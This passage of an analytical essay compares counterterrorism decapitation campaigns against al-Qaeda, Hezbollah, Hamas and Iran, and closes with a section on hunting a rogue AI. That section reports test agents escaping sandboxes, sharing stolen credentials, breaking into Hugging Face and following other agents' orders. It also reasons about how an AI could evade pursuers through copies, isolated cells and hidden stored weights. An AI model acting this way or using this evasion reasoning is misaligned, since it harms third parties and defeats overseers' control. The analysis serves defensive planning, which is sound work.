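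Rigterink also finds little evidence of a backlash. Strikes that killed more civilians did not lead to more attacks. If anything, fewer followed, but she warns against reading this as proof that civilian deaths reduce terrorism, because the trends already differed before the strikes. Mir concludes that the case for protecting civilians may have to rest on morality, since harming them did not seem to make the campaign less effective.

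### What al-Qaeda wrote about the strikes

The papers from bin Laden's house show how al-Qaeda's leaders experienced the drone campaign up to May 2011. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (Loidolt 2022) examines more than 400 of these documents in Arabic, including over 250 letters to or from senior leaders. Loidolt looked for changes in the quality of al-Qaeda's personnel, its efficiency and control, and its safety in the tribal areas.

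At first the group replaced its losses easily. For example, an explosives expert who died in 2008 had already trained successors. The branch that planned attacks abroad struggled sooner. Abu Saleh al-Somali, who took it over in early 2008, described himself as "not competent", and bin Laden eventually agreed. By August 2009, bin Laden was asking his lieutenant Attiya Abd al-Rahman to find a replacement. Attiya could not, partly because strikes had killed two men who might have done the job.

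The shortages spread in 2010. Drones killed a series of men who handled supplies and travel, which delayed the effort to move bin Laden's son Hamzah out of the region. In one letter Attiya reported ten deaths and named no replacements. Late that year he wrote that al-Qaeda had "a severe deficiency in cadres", meaning trained and experienced members. These admissions are unusually strong evidence because Attiya was reporting on his own work to his superior and had little reason to exaggerate his failures. He still listed 14 people who might become good leaders.

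Precautions also slowed the group's work, although its leaders adopted them late. In 2006 a senior leader warned bin Laden that following every security rule would make the group less efficient. In 2008 the leaders were still meeting Taliban delegates and even a journalist. Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, did not order a halt to meetings until April 2010. By early 2011 Attiya was telling bin Laden to expect his next letter in two or three months. The restrictions also delayed a transfer of $1 million to al-Qaeda.

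The letters offer less support for the claim that the leaders lost control. Some Pakistani members wanted to defect in 2010, and the leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen objected to bin Laden's instructions. But Loidolt shows that the leaders had struggled with disobedient subordinates before the restrictions, and that money was running short in 2010. The leaders could still organize complex operations that year, including an attack by about 15 men on Bagram Airfield, the main American base in Afghanistan.

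Rigterink's explanation of the increase in attacks abroad is more plausible for some al-Qaeda branches than for others. By 2010, al-Qaeda's leaders had hardly any contact with their Iraqi branch, so one more death in Pakistan is unlikely to have removed much restraint on it. Other affiliates still asked for guidance and sometimes followed it. The North African branch, for example, changed its ransom demands to match a statement by bin Laden. Rigterink's results do not show how each branch responded.

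### Why some men ignored precautions

In January 2011, Bin Laden authorized a complete evacuation of Waziristan, the part of the tribal areas where drones struck most often. Attiya moved some families out but reported that some of the men refused to go because they "preferred death to being arrested". Their fear was reasonable, since al-Qaeda had moved to the tribal areas because police had arrested so many of its members in Pakistan's cities. Less than a week before American forces killed him in a city, Bin Laden replied that American technology could not catch a fighter who made no security mistakes.

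Following the order meant exchanging one danger for another that these men feared more. Everyday precautions were difficult for a different reason, because each one is an immediate burden and seems to bring little benefit. For example, suppose a commander holds a meeting every week and has a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) of dying in a strike each time. A single meeting looks fairly safe, but his chance of dying within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 percent.

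Suppose the risk per meeting is proportional to the number of strikes. There were about 24 times as many strikes in 2010 as in 2007, so the same commander's risk for all of 2007 would have been only about 2 percent. If he had given up meetings that year, he would have lost a good deal of influence for little extra safety. By 2010 meetings had become deadly, but the commanders who still held them had done so for years without harm.

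Security precautions create a principal-agent problem. A subordinate who keeps using his phone works faster but also endangers the people he calls. Leaders therefore have reason to demand more caution than their subordinates want to take. But to enforce the precautions, leaders need to stay in contact with subordinates, and the precautions are meant to reduce that contact.

### The effect of a death and the effect of pursuit

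Jordan's objection to Johnston's hit-or-miss comparison also applies to Rigterink's. Comparing hits with misses shows the added effect of a leader's death but not the effect of the pursuit, because leaders who survive a strike are also being pursued. A near miss may frighten a group almost as much as a hit, since both show that the CIA had found its leader. Rigterink says her study cannot show how many attacks there would have been if the United States had never used drones against these groups.

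Suppose a group would carry out 20 attacks a month if left alone, and constant surveillance and strikes reduce this to 10. A drone then kills the leader, the group's operatives become harder to control, and attacks rise to 15 a month for a few months. A study that compares strikes that killed the leader with strikes that missed would correctly report a 50 percent increase, while a study that compares the group with a similar one that no drones threatened would correctly report a 25 percent decrease.

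The published estimates suggest that pursuit had a larger effect than the hits. If each of the 15 hits in Rigterink's study led to about 12 extra attacks, they would account for 180 attacks over 12 years. At nine to 13 fewer attacks a month, the drone program would have prevented that many in 14 to 20 months. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different kinds of attack in different places. It also doesn't account for who was attacked. If Rigterink is right about the affiliates, people in Yemen and Iraq suffered more attacks while people in the tribal areas suffered fewer.

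Pursuit may also weaken a leader's control while he is still alive, because he has to stop meeting and calling his men. In the tribal areas, drones also threatened those men, so they lost much of their ability to attack as well as their supervision. An affiliate in a country with fewer drones could lose supervision but still be able to attack. This would explain why attacks fell in one place and rose in another, although no study has tested it directly.

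Killing a leader who is ready to negotiate can do harm that only pursuing him does not. Hakimullah Mehsud, who led the Pakistani Taliban, was reportedly willing to join peace talks when a drone killed him in November 2013. According to Rigterink, his group then split over whether to negotiate, and its attacks rose sharply. Mehsud might have struggled to make his followers accept a deal while he was in hiding, but after his death nobody had the authority to try.

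The benefits of pursuit depend on sustaining it. Mir argues in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* that a government needs detailed knowledge of the population militants hide among, and the ability to act on leads before they go stale. In Pakistan the CIA had a large fleet of drones, nearby bases and secret help from Pakistani intelligence. In Yemen, until 2013, it had a weaker local partner, stricter rules on when to strike and no continuous aerial surveillance of the areas it was targeting. Militants there therefore had less reason to stop meeting or using their phones.

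## What happens when most of a leadership is removed?

Removing most of a group's leaders within weeks can temporarily paralyze it and help force it to stop fighting, which killing one leader rarely does. The main evidence comes from Israel's campaigns against Hamas and Hezbollah, a Lebanese group that Iran helped found and still arms. Both groups still exist, although they lost nearly all their senior commanders after October 2023.

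### One leader at a time

In February 1992 an Israeli airstrike killed Hezbollah's leader, Abbas Musawi. Hassan Nasrallah replaced him and led the group for 32 years. Under Nasrallah, Hezbollah became the most powerful armed group in the region and fought Israel to a stalemate in 2006, according to an Associated Press report that WTOP carried in May 2026. The strike made way for an unusually able successor, though nobody can know how Hezbollah would have fared under Musawi.

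Israel killed Ahmed Yassin, the founder and spiritual leader of Hamas, in March 2004. In a newspaper poll on the night of the killing, 60 percent of Israelis supported it, although 81 percent expected it to increase terrorism. Less than four weeks later, Israel killed his successor, Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi. Hamas won the Palestinian election of 2006 and seized Gaza in 2007.

Both men died during the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. Hafez and Hatfield (2006), in *Do Targeted Assassinations Work?*, counted about 151 targeted killings by Israel between November 2000 and June 2004. They tested whether the killings deterred attacks on Israelis, provoked them, disrupted the groups over time, or reduced violence only in combination with army raids. They counted foiled attacks as well as successful ones, because a group that Israel stops at a checkpoint has not been deterred. Across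 191 weeks of data, they looked for a change in violence in the week of a killing and in each of the next four weeks.

Hafez and Hatfield concluded that Israel's targeted killings during the Palestinian uprising neither reduced nor increased attacks. In one model, each killing was followed by about 0.7 extra attacks three weeks later, but killings accounted for only 0.5 percent of the variation in violence, and the study ran so many tests that a few such results would be expected by chance. The share of attacks that succeeded fell during the uprising, but they suggest that Israel's separation barrier, checkpoints and better intelligence explain this more plausibly than the killings do.

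"No effect" is a stronger conclusion than their figures support. In another of their models, each killing is associated with 0.08 fewer attacks in the same week, but the published significance level implies that the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 fewer attacks to 0.3 more. At the favorable end of that range, 151 killings would have prevented about 70 attacks, an effect too small for the model to distinguish from zero. Israel may also have killed more people when it expected more attacks, which would hide a benefit. The data end less than three months after Yassin's death, so they cannot show how losing him affected Hamas in the long run.

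In *Shape of Things to Come*, Jaeger and Paserman (2009) studied the same uprising and found that the killings did reduce the violence Palestinians carried out. The violence they intended rose when Israel killed few people and fell when it killed more, so a few killings may anger a group without disabling it. Kirchofer suggests in *Targeted Killings and Compellence* that numbers could also matter because a long campaign threatens to leave a group without leaders. That would endanger its cause, so even members willing to die may hold back.

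### Seventeen days in 2024

Hezbollah began firing at Israel on October 8, 2023, the day after Hamas's attack. Israel killed Hezbollah commanders one after another for eleven months, and the group kept firing. Klein (2024), in *Counter-Terrorism Targeted Killing of Hassan Nasrallah. Is Hezbollah Weaker?*, counts at least 25 senior fighters and commanders killed from January through August 2024. Israel then struck most of the remaining leadership in 17 days.

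| Date in 2024 | What Israel did |
|---|---|
| September 17–18 | Blew up thousands of pagers, then handheld radios, that Hezbollah's members carried |
| September 20 | Killed Ibrahim Aqil, a commander of the elite Radwan Force |
| September 24 | Killed Ibrahim Qubaisi, who ran the missile forces |
| September 27 | Killed Nasrallah in a bunker in Beirut |
| October 3 | Killed Hashem Safieddine, Nasrallah's likely successor |

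The exploding devices killed dozens of people, some of them civilians, and injured thousands. They did little direct damage to the top leadership, but they put many lower-ranking members out of action and gave the rest reason to distrust their equipment.

Hezbollah also lost knowledge when so many of its commanders were killed. Naharnet's *Israeli report* (2026) relays accounts that Lebanese sources and Shiite clerics gave to the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Each commander had known about weapons depots, routes and plans, and had built his own contacts. Hezbollah had compartmentalized this knowledge to protect it from spies, so a replacement did not always learn what his predecessor had known. One cleric said that the Israelis watching a unit by drone sometimes knew more about it than its new commander did.

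A group can lose more knowledge when many commanders die at once than when the same number die over time. Suppose a group has 30 commanders, and three of them know the location of any given weapons depot. If one of the three dies, the other two can brief his replacement, and no knowledge is lost. If ten of the 30 commanders, chosen at random, die at once, there is a 3 percent chance that all three who know a particular depot's location are among them. If 20 die at once, the chance is 28 percent, more than nine times as high. But if the same 20 deaths are spread over several years, with time for a briefing after each, the group may lose almost no knowledge.

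A Hezbollah member told the French newspaper Le Figaro that "for ten days, no one answered calls" after Nasrallah's death. Iran International, an outlet opposed to the Iranian government, relayed the account in *Iran helped Hezbollah rebuild command structure in Lebanon*. Yet some units could evidently fight for a while without orders from Beirut. Fighters in southern Lebanon resisted the Israeli troops who invaded on October 1, and others kept launching rockets.

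Hezbollah took a month to name Naim Qassem, Nasrallah's deputy, as its new leader. A ceasefire took effect on November 27. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, November 26, 2024* called its terms "tantamount to a Hezbollah defeat" because the group had abandoned several of its earlier demands. Michigan Public's *Israel has hunted its top enemies around the Middle East*, an NPR report from 2025, attributes the outcome to Nasrallah's death, the pager attacks and the ground invasion together. Killing commanders one by one had not produced such terms, but Israel did not try the pager attacks or the invasion without the killings, so their separate contributions are unknown.

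### Hezbollah fights again

Hezbollah largely held its fire for the next 15 months, while Israeli attacks killed about 500 people in Lebanon. It resumed firing on March 2, 2026, two days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. By March 21 it had launched hundreds of missiles, some of them in a joint attack with Iran on March 11.

Iranian officers had prepared Hezbollah for this war, according to *How Iran's IRGC rebooted Lebanon's Hezbollah to be ready for war* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Arab News and based mainly on anonymous sources. Two of the sources said that officers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, arrived shortly after the 2024 ceasefire, and one put their number at about 100. The officers retrained fighters, oversaw rearmament and replaced the old hierarchy with small units that knew little about each other's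 operations. Israeli intelligence had penetrated the old hierarchy, which helped it find Hezbollah's leaders. Andreas Krieg of King's College London compares the new structure to the very small cells that Hezbollah used in the 1980s.

According to Le Figaro, Iranian officers arrived about two weeks after Nasrallah's death and rebuilt the military structure in ten days. Both accounts could be right if the officers made emergency repairs in October and began a fuller reorganization after the ceasefire.

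Younger men now run many of Hezbollah's units. In *من يقود «الحزب» بعد اغتيال إسرائيل قادته وكوادره؟* (roughly, "Who leads the party after Israel assassinated its commanders and cadres?"), Kassem Kassir, a writer close to the group, told the journalist Paula Astih that the new commanders are in their thirties and forties and had trained for leadership in advance. Ali al-Amin, a Lebanese critic of the group, told her that they cannot make up for the losses and that rival centers of power have emerged. *HEZBOLLAH REBUILDING*, from The Yeshiva World, an Orthodox Jewish news site hostile to Hezbollah, also describes smaller units under younger commanders and reports that the quality of leadership has not recovered.

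How far Iran controls the group is less clear. *Hezbollah as we know it died with Nasrallah* (2026), from the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS, cites sources close to Hezbollah who say that Qassem has failed to fill the void Nasrallah left and that Iran makes the main decisions. Kassir and Mohsen Rezaei, a senior Iranian official, both deny that Iran manages the fighting. A Lebanese security source told Reuters that he believed the Iranians were helping to pace the war but were not involved in the details of choosing targets. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's Guards in Lebanon* finds growing evidence of a direct Iranian role but cannot establish the scale of that role.

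In November 2026 the same newspaper reported, in *From Tehran to Beirut* (2026), that Lebanese officials had received assurances that Hezbollah does not intend to join another war in support of Iran. If the assurances are sincere, either Hezbollah still makes some decisions for itself or Iran has agreed that it should stay out.

Jordan attributes a group's resilience to its bureaucracy, local support and ideology. Iran's help to Hezbollah points to another source, since a friendly state can lend experienced officers to a group that has lost its own. Four days after Nasrallah's death, Klein correctly predicted that Hezbollah would survive. He reasoned that it was large, old, religious and well connected, and noted that allies can train a new leader and restore order.

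### Broken or adapted?

The renewed war harmed both Hezbollah and Lebanon. Israeli troops invaded again on March 16 and occupied roughly 600 square kilometers of the south. Israeli strikes have killed more than 4,000 people in Lebanon since March 2. A ceasefire took effect on April 16, but Israel was still bombing the south on December 5, according to *İsrail'in ateşkese rağmen Lübnan'ın güneyine yönelik saldırıları sürüyor*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

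There is a strong case that Israel broke Hezbollah as a conventional force. Before the war, the group had plans to invade northern Israel and fire thousands of rockets in a coordinated barrage. In *From a large terror army to a decentralized guerilla threat*, Beeri (2026) judges that it can no longer do either. He puts its arsenal at fewer than 15,000 rockets, compared with common prewar estimates of 120,000 to 200,000. Beeri works for the Alma Center, an Israeli research organization, and published the article on a partisan Israeli site, but Reuters also described Hezbollah's power in March as below its earlier peak.

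Estimates of Hezbollah's manpower losses are harder to reconcile. According to Israeli assessments relayed by Naharnet, the campaign put a third to a half of its operational manpower out of action. Beeri estimates that Israel has killed about 10,000 members and that just under 40,000 regulars and tens of thousands of reservists remain, which would make the dead less than a fifth of the total. Both estimates can be right only if the wounded greatly outnumber the dead, or if "operational manpower" excludes most of the reserves.

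Beeri also writes that Hezbollah "has not been defeated". He describes a shift to small cells, explosive charges, drones and scattered rocket fire, slowed by a shortage of skilled drone operators. In March, an Israeli military spokesperson called the group relevant and dangerous. In June, Ben Kimon reported for an Israeli news site that Hezbollah was gathering intelligence (*Hezbollah regroups as Israel holds fire under Lebanon ceasefire*, 2026). In September, Israel's foreign ministry accused the group of repeated drone attacks (Naharnet, *Israel accuses Hezbollah of repeatedly violating ceasefire agreement*, 2026).

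Israeli officials have reason to advertise their success, but also to stress the remaining danger, since it justifies further strikes. Hezbollah's actions in 2026 are better evidence that it adapted than these statements are. It fired hundreds of missiles and fought Israeli troops on the ground after losing nearly every leader who had planned for such a war. Its army is now much weaker, but it can still fight as a guerrilla force.

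### What the killings did and did not cause

Hezbollah also lost weapons, territory and supply routes, and each would have weakened it even if Nasrallah had lived.

| What Hezbollah lost | Probable main cause | Recovery by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central command | The killings and the exploding devices | Rebuilt in a new form with Iranian help |
| Commanders' knowledge and contacts | The killings | Partial |
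| Most of its rockets | Israeli bombing, its own launches and poor resupply | Little |
| Positions near the border | Israeli ground invasions | Little |
| The land route through Syria | The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 | None apparent |

Timing helps separate these causes. When Hezbollah's leaders stopped answering calls in the fall of 2024, the group still had a large arsenal and a friendly government in Syria, so the killings and exploding devices most likely caused its paralysis. By March 2026 the group had a working command again but far fewer rockets and no easy way to replace them, so the loss of leaders cannot explain much of its weakness then.

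Badawi (2025), in *The Sanctuary-Vulnerability Tradeoff*, gives more weight to supplies. He argues that Hezbollah grew strong by relying on Iranian weapons and Syrian territory, but that this reliance gave Israel a few vulnerable points to attack. His argument explains the slow recovery well but the sudden collapse less well, because the land route stayed open, though under attack, until after the ceasefire. Badawi also dates the campaign against the leadership to between November 2024 and January 2025, but Nasrallah and most of his commanders were already dead by then.

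His numbers add little to the argument. He gives Hezbollah a resilience score of 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.6 for Hamas and 0.7 for the Houthis, the Iranian-backed group that rules much of Yemen, but he does not publish the values behind the scores. He also estimates that Israel stopped 60 to 70 percent of overland shipments in 2024 without listing the shipments.

The killings probably made some of the material losses worse. NPR's report links Hezbollah's weakness to the fall of Assad, whom its fighters had helped keep in power during Syria's civil war. Hezbollah might also have hidden more of its rockets if its commanders had survived. The material losses could, in turn, have made the killings harder to recover from, since Hezbollah might have needed less help from Iran if its supply lines had stayed open.

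Hezbollah has also weakened politically. Under an American-brokered plan that began in July 2026, the Lebanese army is to confiscate Hezbollah's weapons in parts of the south as Israeli troops withdraw in phases, according to Al-Monitor's *Lebanese army deploys in southern town after Israeli withdrawal, official says* (2026). If the plan works, it could limit the group's recovery in a way that killing another commander would not. Mohanad Hage Ali of the Carnegie Middle East Center in Beirut told the Associated Press that even a military defeat "doesn't work" without political follow-through.

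### Hamas and its short-lived commanders

Israel also killed most of Hamas's senior leaders, but over two years instead of a few weeks. Ismail Haniyeh, the head of Hamas's political wing, died in an explosion in Tehran in July 2024. NPR describes him as one of the group's more moderate leaders, who was more open to a ceasefire. His replacement, Yahya Sinwar, was a hard-liner whom Israel accused of masterminding the October 2023 attack. Israeli troops killed Sinwar in October 2024.

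Each commander of the military wing in Gaza has lasted less time than his predecessor, except Izz al-Din al-Haddad, who lasted longer.

| Commander | Time in command | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammed Deif | 22 years | July 13, 2024 |
| Mohammed Sinwar, Yahya's brother | About 6 months | May 13, 2025 |
| Izz al-Din al-Haddad | About 11 months | May 15, 2026 |
| Mohammed Odeh | 11 days | May 26, 2026 |

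Deif, like Nasrallah, owed his long career partly to an earlier Israeli strike. He had taken over after Israel killed Salah Shehadeh in 2002.

Such short terms must hurt Hamas, because a man who commands for 11 days has little time to win over subordinates or learn what his predecessor had arranged. Odeh's death also suggests that Israel could still find the group's leaders after more than two years of war. But Hamas has kept filling the post, and Odeh brought experience to it as a former intelligence chief of the military wing.

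Nasser Khdour of ACLED, which tracks political violence, told the Associated Press that killing senior commanders is unlikely by itself to make Hamas disarm or accept the loss of its role in Gaza. The October 2025 ceasefire is also weak evidence that the killings worked. It came a year after Yahya Sinwar's death and a month after an Israeli strike in Qatar failed to kill the group's political leaders. By then Israel had devastated Gaza and killed tens of thousands of people there, so the effect of any commander's death is impossible to isolate.

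Hamas lost leaders more slowly than Hezbollah did, which may be one reason it never seemed to suffer a similar paralysis. The survivors usually had months to adjust before the next loss. Hamas's tunnels and scattered units may matter just as much, and comparing only two groups can't show which difference was decisive.

Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division of Israeli military intelligence, said in March 2026 that targeted killings "by themselves" do not dramatically change a group's ability to carry out attacks. He does not expect them to settle a war, but he thinks they are worthwhile because they weaken Israel's enemies and change who leads them.

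### The killing of Ali Khamenei

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an Israeli airstrike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. The opening strikes also killed dozens of other senior officials. An interim council took over the next day, as Iran's constitution provides. A body of senior clerics then chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him, and Iran announced the appointment on March 9. Yeganeh (2026) points out in *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* that the political system was still intact nearly seven months after the attack.

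Iran replaced its leader in about nine days, while Hezbollah took a month and al-Qaeda took six weeks after bin Laden's death. Unlike a hidden group, a state can publish its rules of succession, and its officials hold known posts with staffs, budgets and records. A new official can take over a dead predecessor's work without first finding his contacts. This openness also makes a state's leaders easier to locate, but attackers would have to destroy many institutions to stop the state from functioning.

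Yeganeh draws on the political scientist Robert Pape, who argues that modern war is too complex for any government to direct in detail from the top. Even Stalin sent representatives to the front with authority to take command. Iran went further. According to L'Orient Today's *Revolutionary Guard in command during war adopts a stricter stance*, the Guards' commanders had delegated tasks to lower ranks before the war, and their units could act on general instructions given in advance.

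A state can survive while its policy changes. Yeganeh gives the example of Venezuela, where Delcy Rodríguez has offered only token resistance to American demands since replacing Nicolás Maduro. Iran's policy seems to have hardened instead, and the Associated Press reports that Mojtaba Khamenei is seen as even less compromising than his father. His father's killing also helped reopen the war in Lebanon. Hezbollah's first attack on March 2 was a response to that killing, although the group later said it was defending Lebanon and that its decision had nothing to do with Iran.

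Delegation helped Iran keep fighting, but it also made the war harder to contain. In the first week, Iran fired on Turkey, a member of NATO. Iran's foreign minister said that military units were following instructions given in advance, not direct orders from the political leadership.

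## Would a manhunt work against a rogue AI?

Removing a rogue AI's copies one at a time would probably fail, because the AI could start an identical copy on any computer it still had. Taking away the computers, money and accounts the copies depend on has a better chance, though it may only keep the AI small. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

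### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The tests ran in sandboxes, which are isolated environments. Agents (running copies of a model that can use software tools) were not supposed to reach the internet or one another from inside them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. Many of that model's agents were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, so they looked for the answers elsewhere.

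In May, some of the agents had begun leaving notes on an internal server that supplied software packages. The notes grew into a message board where agents helped one another by sharing passwords, discoveries and ways onto the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed the incident over six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. About 1,200 agents used a message board between July 7 and 13, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026).

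OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop the tests. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials. This also wiped the message board, which the people leading the response did not yet know about. The rebuilt server came online early on July 6. OpenAI's technical report shows that by the afternoon of July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new board.

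Regeneration therefore took less than three days. The research model was in training while the first board existed, so its agents may have learned to look for such channels, and wiping a server could not remove what the model had learned.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and shares them |
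| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 | OpenAI links them to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 23 | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work involving the model family |
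| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version from the same family |

Language models helped Hugging Face notice the intrusion by sorting its security alerts and picking out signs of an attack, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). AI agents then worked through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had blocked this work because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company used a model it could run on its own computers.

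OpenAI's discovery was partly luck. The July 19 alert was about attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server, so its investigators might have reached the same answer without the alert, though probably later.

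After the agents regained internet access, OpenAI took 11 days to notice what they were doing and another 10 to shut down the last version it found. The hunt was still easy in one respect, because the models ran on OpenAI's own computers and the company did not need anyone's permission to turn them off.

### Find, fix, finish and exploit

The two companies' published accounts describe agents running on a developer's own computers. We can only infer how the targeting cycle would work against copies on machines with many different owners, because the pursuers would lack OpenAI's records and its power to shut systems down.

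Both companies found the agents by noticing unusual activity on their own systems. A rogue AI that attacked well-defended companies would presumably be detected the same way. One that earned money through ordinary online work might attract little attention, just as Iraq's insurgents were hard to distinguish from civilians. It would still need computers that use electricity, connect to a network and belong to somebody, and the owners' bills and records would give pursuers places to start.

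Fixing an AI's location would probably be harder than fixing a person's. Hugging Face reported that the agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes and that the channel controlling the attack moved between public services. A drone can follow a commander's car when he leaves a house, but an AI with access to computers in two countries could stop work in one and continue in the other within minutes. Pursuers might do better to fix something that moves less often, such as the account used to pay for the computers.

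The finish would be to delete a copy, disconnect its machine or seize the hardware. OpenAI could do this on its own authority. On computers that someone else owned, pursuers would need help from the owner, a court or a foreign government, and the other copies could keep working while they waited. Pursuers would also struggle to know when they had stopped every copy. OpenAI found its last stray version six days after its staff had reported the whole family shut down, even though it had built the models and owned the computers. Anyone hunting an AI across the internet wouldn't know how many copies existed, just as McChrystal's staff never knew how many operatives they were looking for.

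Exploitation looks more promising, and there is published evidence on it. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also had many of the agents' written reasoning steps, in which agents described what they were trying to do and sometimes doubted whether it was allowed. Software can read a captured log in hours, whereas Task Force 714 once waited weeks for the translation of a bag of papers. If the copies share a message board, one log may expose hundreds of them.

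A rogue AI could reduce this danger by dividing its copies into cells that do not communicate. Like human groups that operate in secret, it would then be less effective, because its cells could not pool their discoveries the way the agents at OpenAI did.

### What a lost copy costs

A human leader is worth removing because his skill, authority and contacts are hard to replace. A new copy of an AI has all the skill of the copy it replaces. It lacks only what the old copy learned while running, such as a password or the details of a half-finished job. If the copies keep shared notes, the new one can recover much of that information.

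The bomb maker in an earlier example shows how much this matters, since his group lost the equivalent of two months of attacks when he was arrested. Suppose one copy of an AI coordinates all the others, and losing it stops all work for an hour until another copy reads its notes and takes over. Measured in lost time, the bomb maker's arrest does more than 1,400 times as much damage.

Copying has a similar effect on a campaign of attrition. In the earlier example, 200 raids a month kept a militant network steady at 400 operatives. Suppose that a rogue AI has 400 copies, each on its own machine, and that each operation deletes 0.3 copies on average. If the AI keeps control of the machines, it can restart each lost copy within, say, an hour. Three hundred operations a month would delete 90 copies, but the AI would lose only 90 of its 288,000 hours of running time and would still have 400 copies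 at the end of the month.

The result changes if the pursuers take the machines. Suppose each machine earns $3,000 a month after running costs, and a new one costs $20,000. Four hundred machines would earn enough to buy 60 more each month, so the earlier calculation applies again, with purchased machines in place of recruits.

| What an operation removes | How the AI or group replaces it | Operations a month to hold 400 steady |
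|---|---|---|
| Operatives | 60 recruits a month | 200 |
| Copies, but not their machines | A restart within an hour | No realistic number |
| Machines | 60 purchases a month | 200 |
| Machines, after pursuers halve the AI's income | 30 purchases a month | 100 |

The figures are invented, but they show why pursuers should count machines and income instead of deleted copies. A force that reported 90 deletions a month would appear to be making progress while achieving almost nothing.

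An AI that buys machines from its earnings can also be easier to wear down than a network that relies on recruits, because as it loses machines it earns less and can buy fewer replacements. At 300 operations a month, it would lose all 400 machines within eight months, while the militant network in the same example would last about 13. But a larger AI could keep growing despite the same number of operations. With 700 machines, it could buy 105 a month, more than the 90 it would lose. The tipping point is 600 machines, so the campaign could fail if a delay of a few months let the AI grow past that number.

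The eight-month estimate, like the 13-month one, is too hopeful because the last targets are harder to find than the first. Stored copies of the model add a difficulty with no close human parallel. They use no computing power and earn no money, so they may leave no trace until someone or something runs them.

Suppose the pursuers shut down all but four of the 400 machines at once. If the AI then grows by 15 percent a month from its earnings, it needs almost three years to get back to 400. If it doubles every month by breaking into other people's computers, it needs less than seven months. Making computers harder to break into could therefore gain the pursuers more time than finding two or three of the four remaining machines.

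### What favors the hunters

A rogue AI's most obvious weakness is its need for computing power. The most capable models need many specialized chips, and a few companies make those chips or rent them out. Some proposals for controlling the chips borrow from controls on nuclear material. Governments would monitor shipments, track who holds the chips, and use features built into the chips to check their location. Such a system would not find every copy of the AI, but it could limit how many copies the AI could run. It would work less well against a smaller model that runs on ordinary computers, because there are too many of those to track.

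Money and hosting are weaknesses too. An AI that rents its computers needs a way to pay, and the hosting company can close its account. Each payment connects the AI to a bank, customer or human operator that may keep records. Cutting off one supplier will rarely stop an AI with several, but an outage at a hosting company can hit every copy that runs there, even those in cells that hold no information about one another.

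Copies also share their faults. A captured militant can describe his friends, but testing him would not show exactly how they would react to a trap. Pursuers who captured a copy of an AI could run it thousands of times in different situations and look for behavior that gives it away, which might then help them detect many other copies. This is inference, but OpenAI did something similar after the incident when it built a test of how often its models tried to compromise the computers they ran on. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT.

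That result also shows the limits of studying one copy. The same model behaved very differently under different instructions, so a captured copy might mislead investigators unless they also had its instructions and notes. Agents in the incident also behaved differently from one another, so investigators could learn from a captured copy what the others might do, but not which of them would do it. Some read the message board and refused to take part. One wrote that the others were "clearly unethical", and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

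The incident also showed that agents often trusted instructions from other agents without checking where they came from. One hesitated to run unauthorized code at Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Pursuers who controlled a channel that agents used to communicate might be able to post false orders or spread distrust, as the fear of informers did among militants in Pakistan. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which should make them safer in ordinary use but would also make an escaped model harder to fool.

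### Could copies stay hidden?

In an early assessment, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR argued that rogue AI agents could spread across many hidden clusters of computers, and that authorities would find it impractical to locate and shut down most of them. Defenders of this view compare the clusters to the cells of insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have rarely eliminated despite spending heavily. If each cluster used different security measures, discovering one might reveal little about the others. On this view, an AI would not need superhuman abilities to survive, since human groups have managed it.

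The comparison with insurgents supports only part of that conclusion. Al-Qaeda in Iraq survived years of raids, but it was left with perhaps 700 members and could do much less than before. Hidden clusters of a rogue AI might also survive without being able to do great harm. They would have to earn money without drawing attention, and every precaution would slow their work.

Another objection is that the pursuers may gain an advantage over time. If governments guarded new chips more closely, rogue copies would have to run on aging hardware while the pursuers gained better computers and better AI. A rogue AI that could not train a successor would fall behind. This objection is weaker if the AI can steal newer models or persuade people to supply it, and weaker still in the first weeks after an escape, before governments have tightened controls.

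One problem with the argument about separate security arrangements is that clusters may make the same mistakes even if they never communicate, because copies of one model are likely to favor the same solutions. Nobody has published a test of how much their choices would differ.

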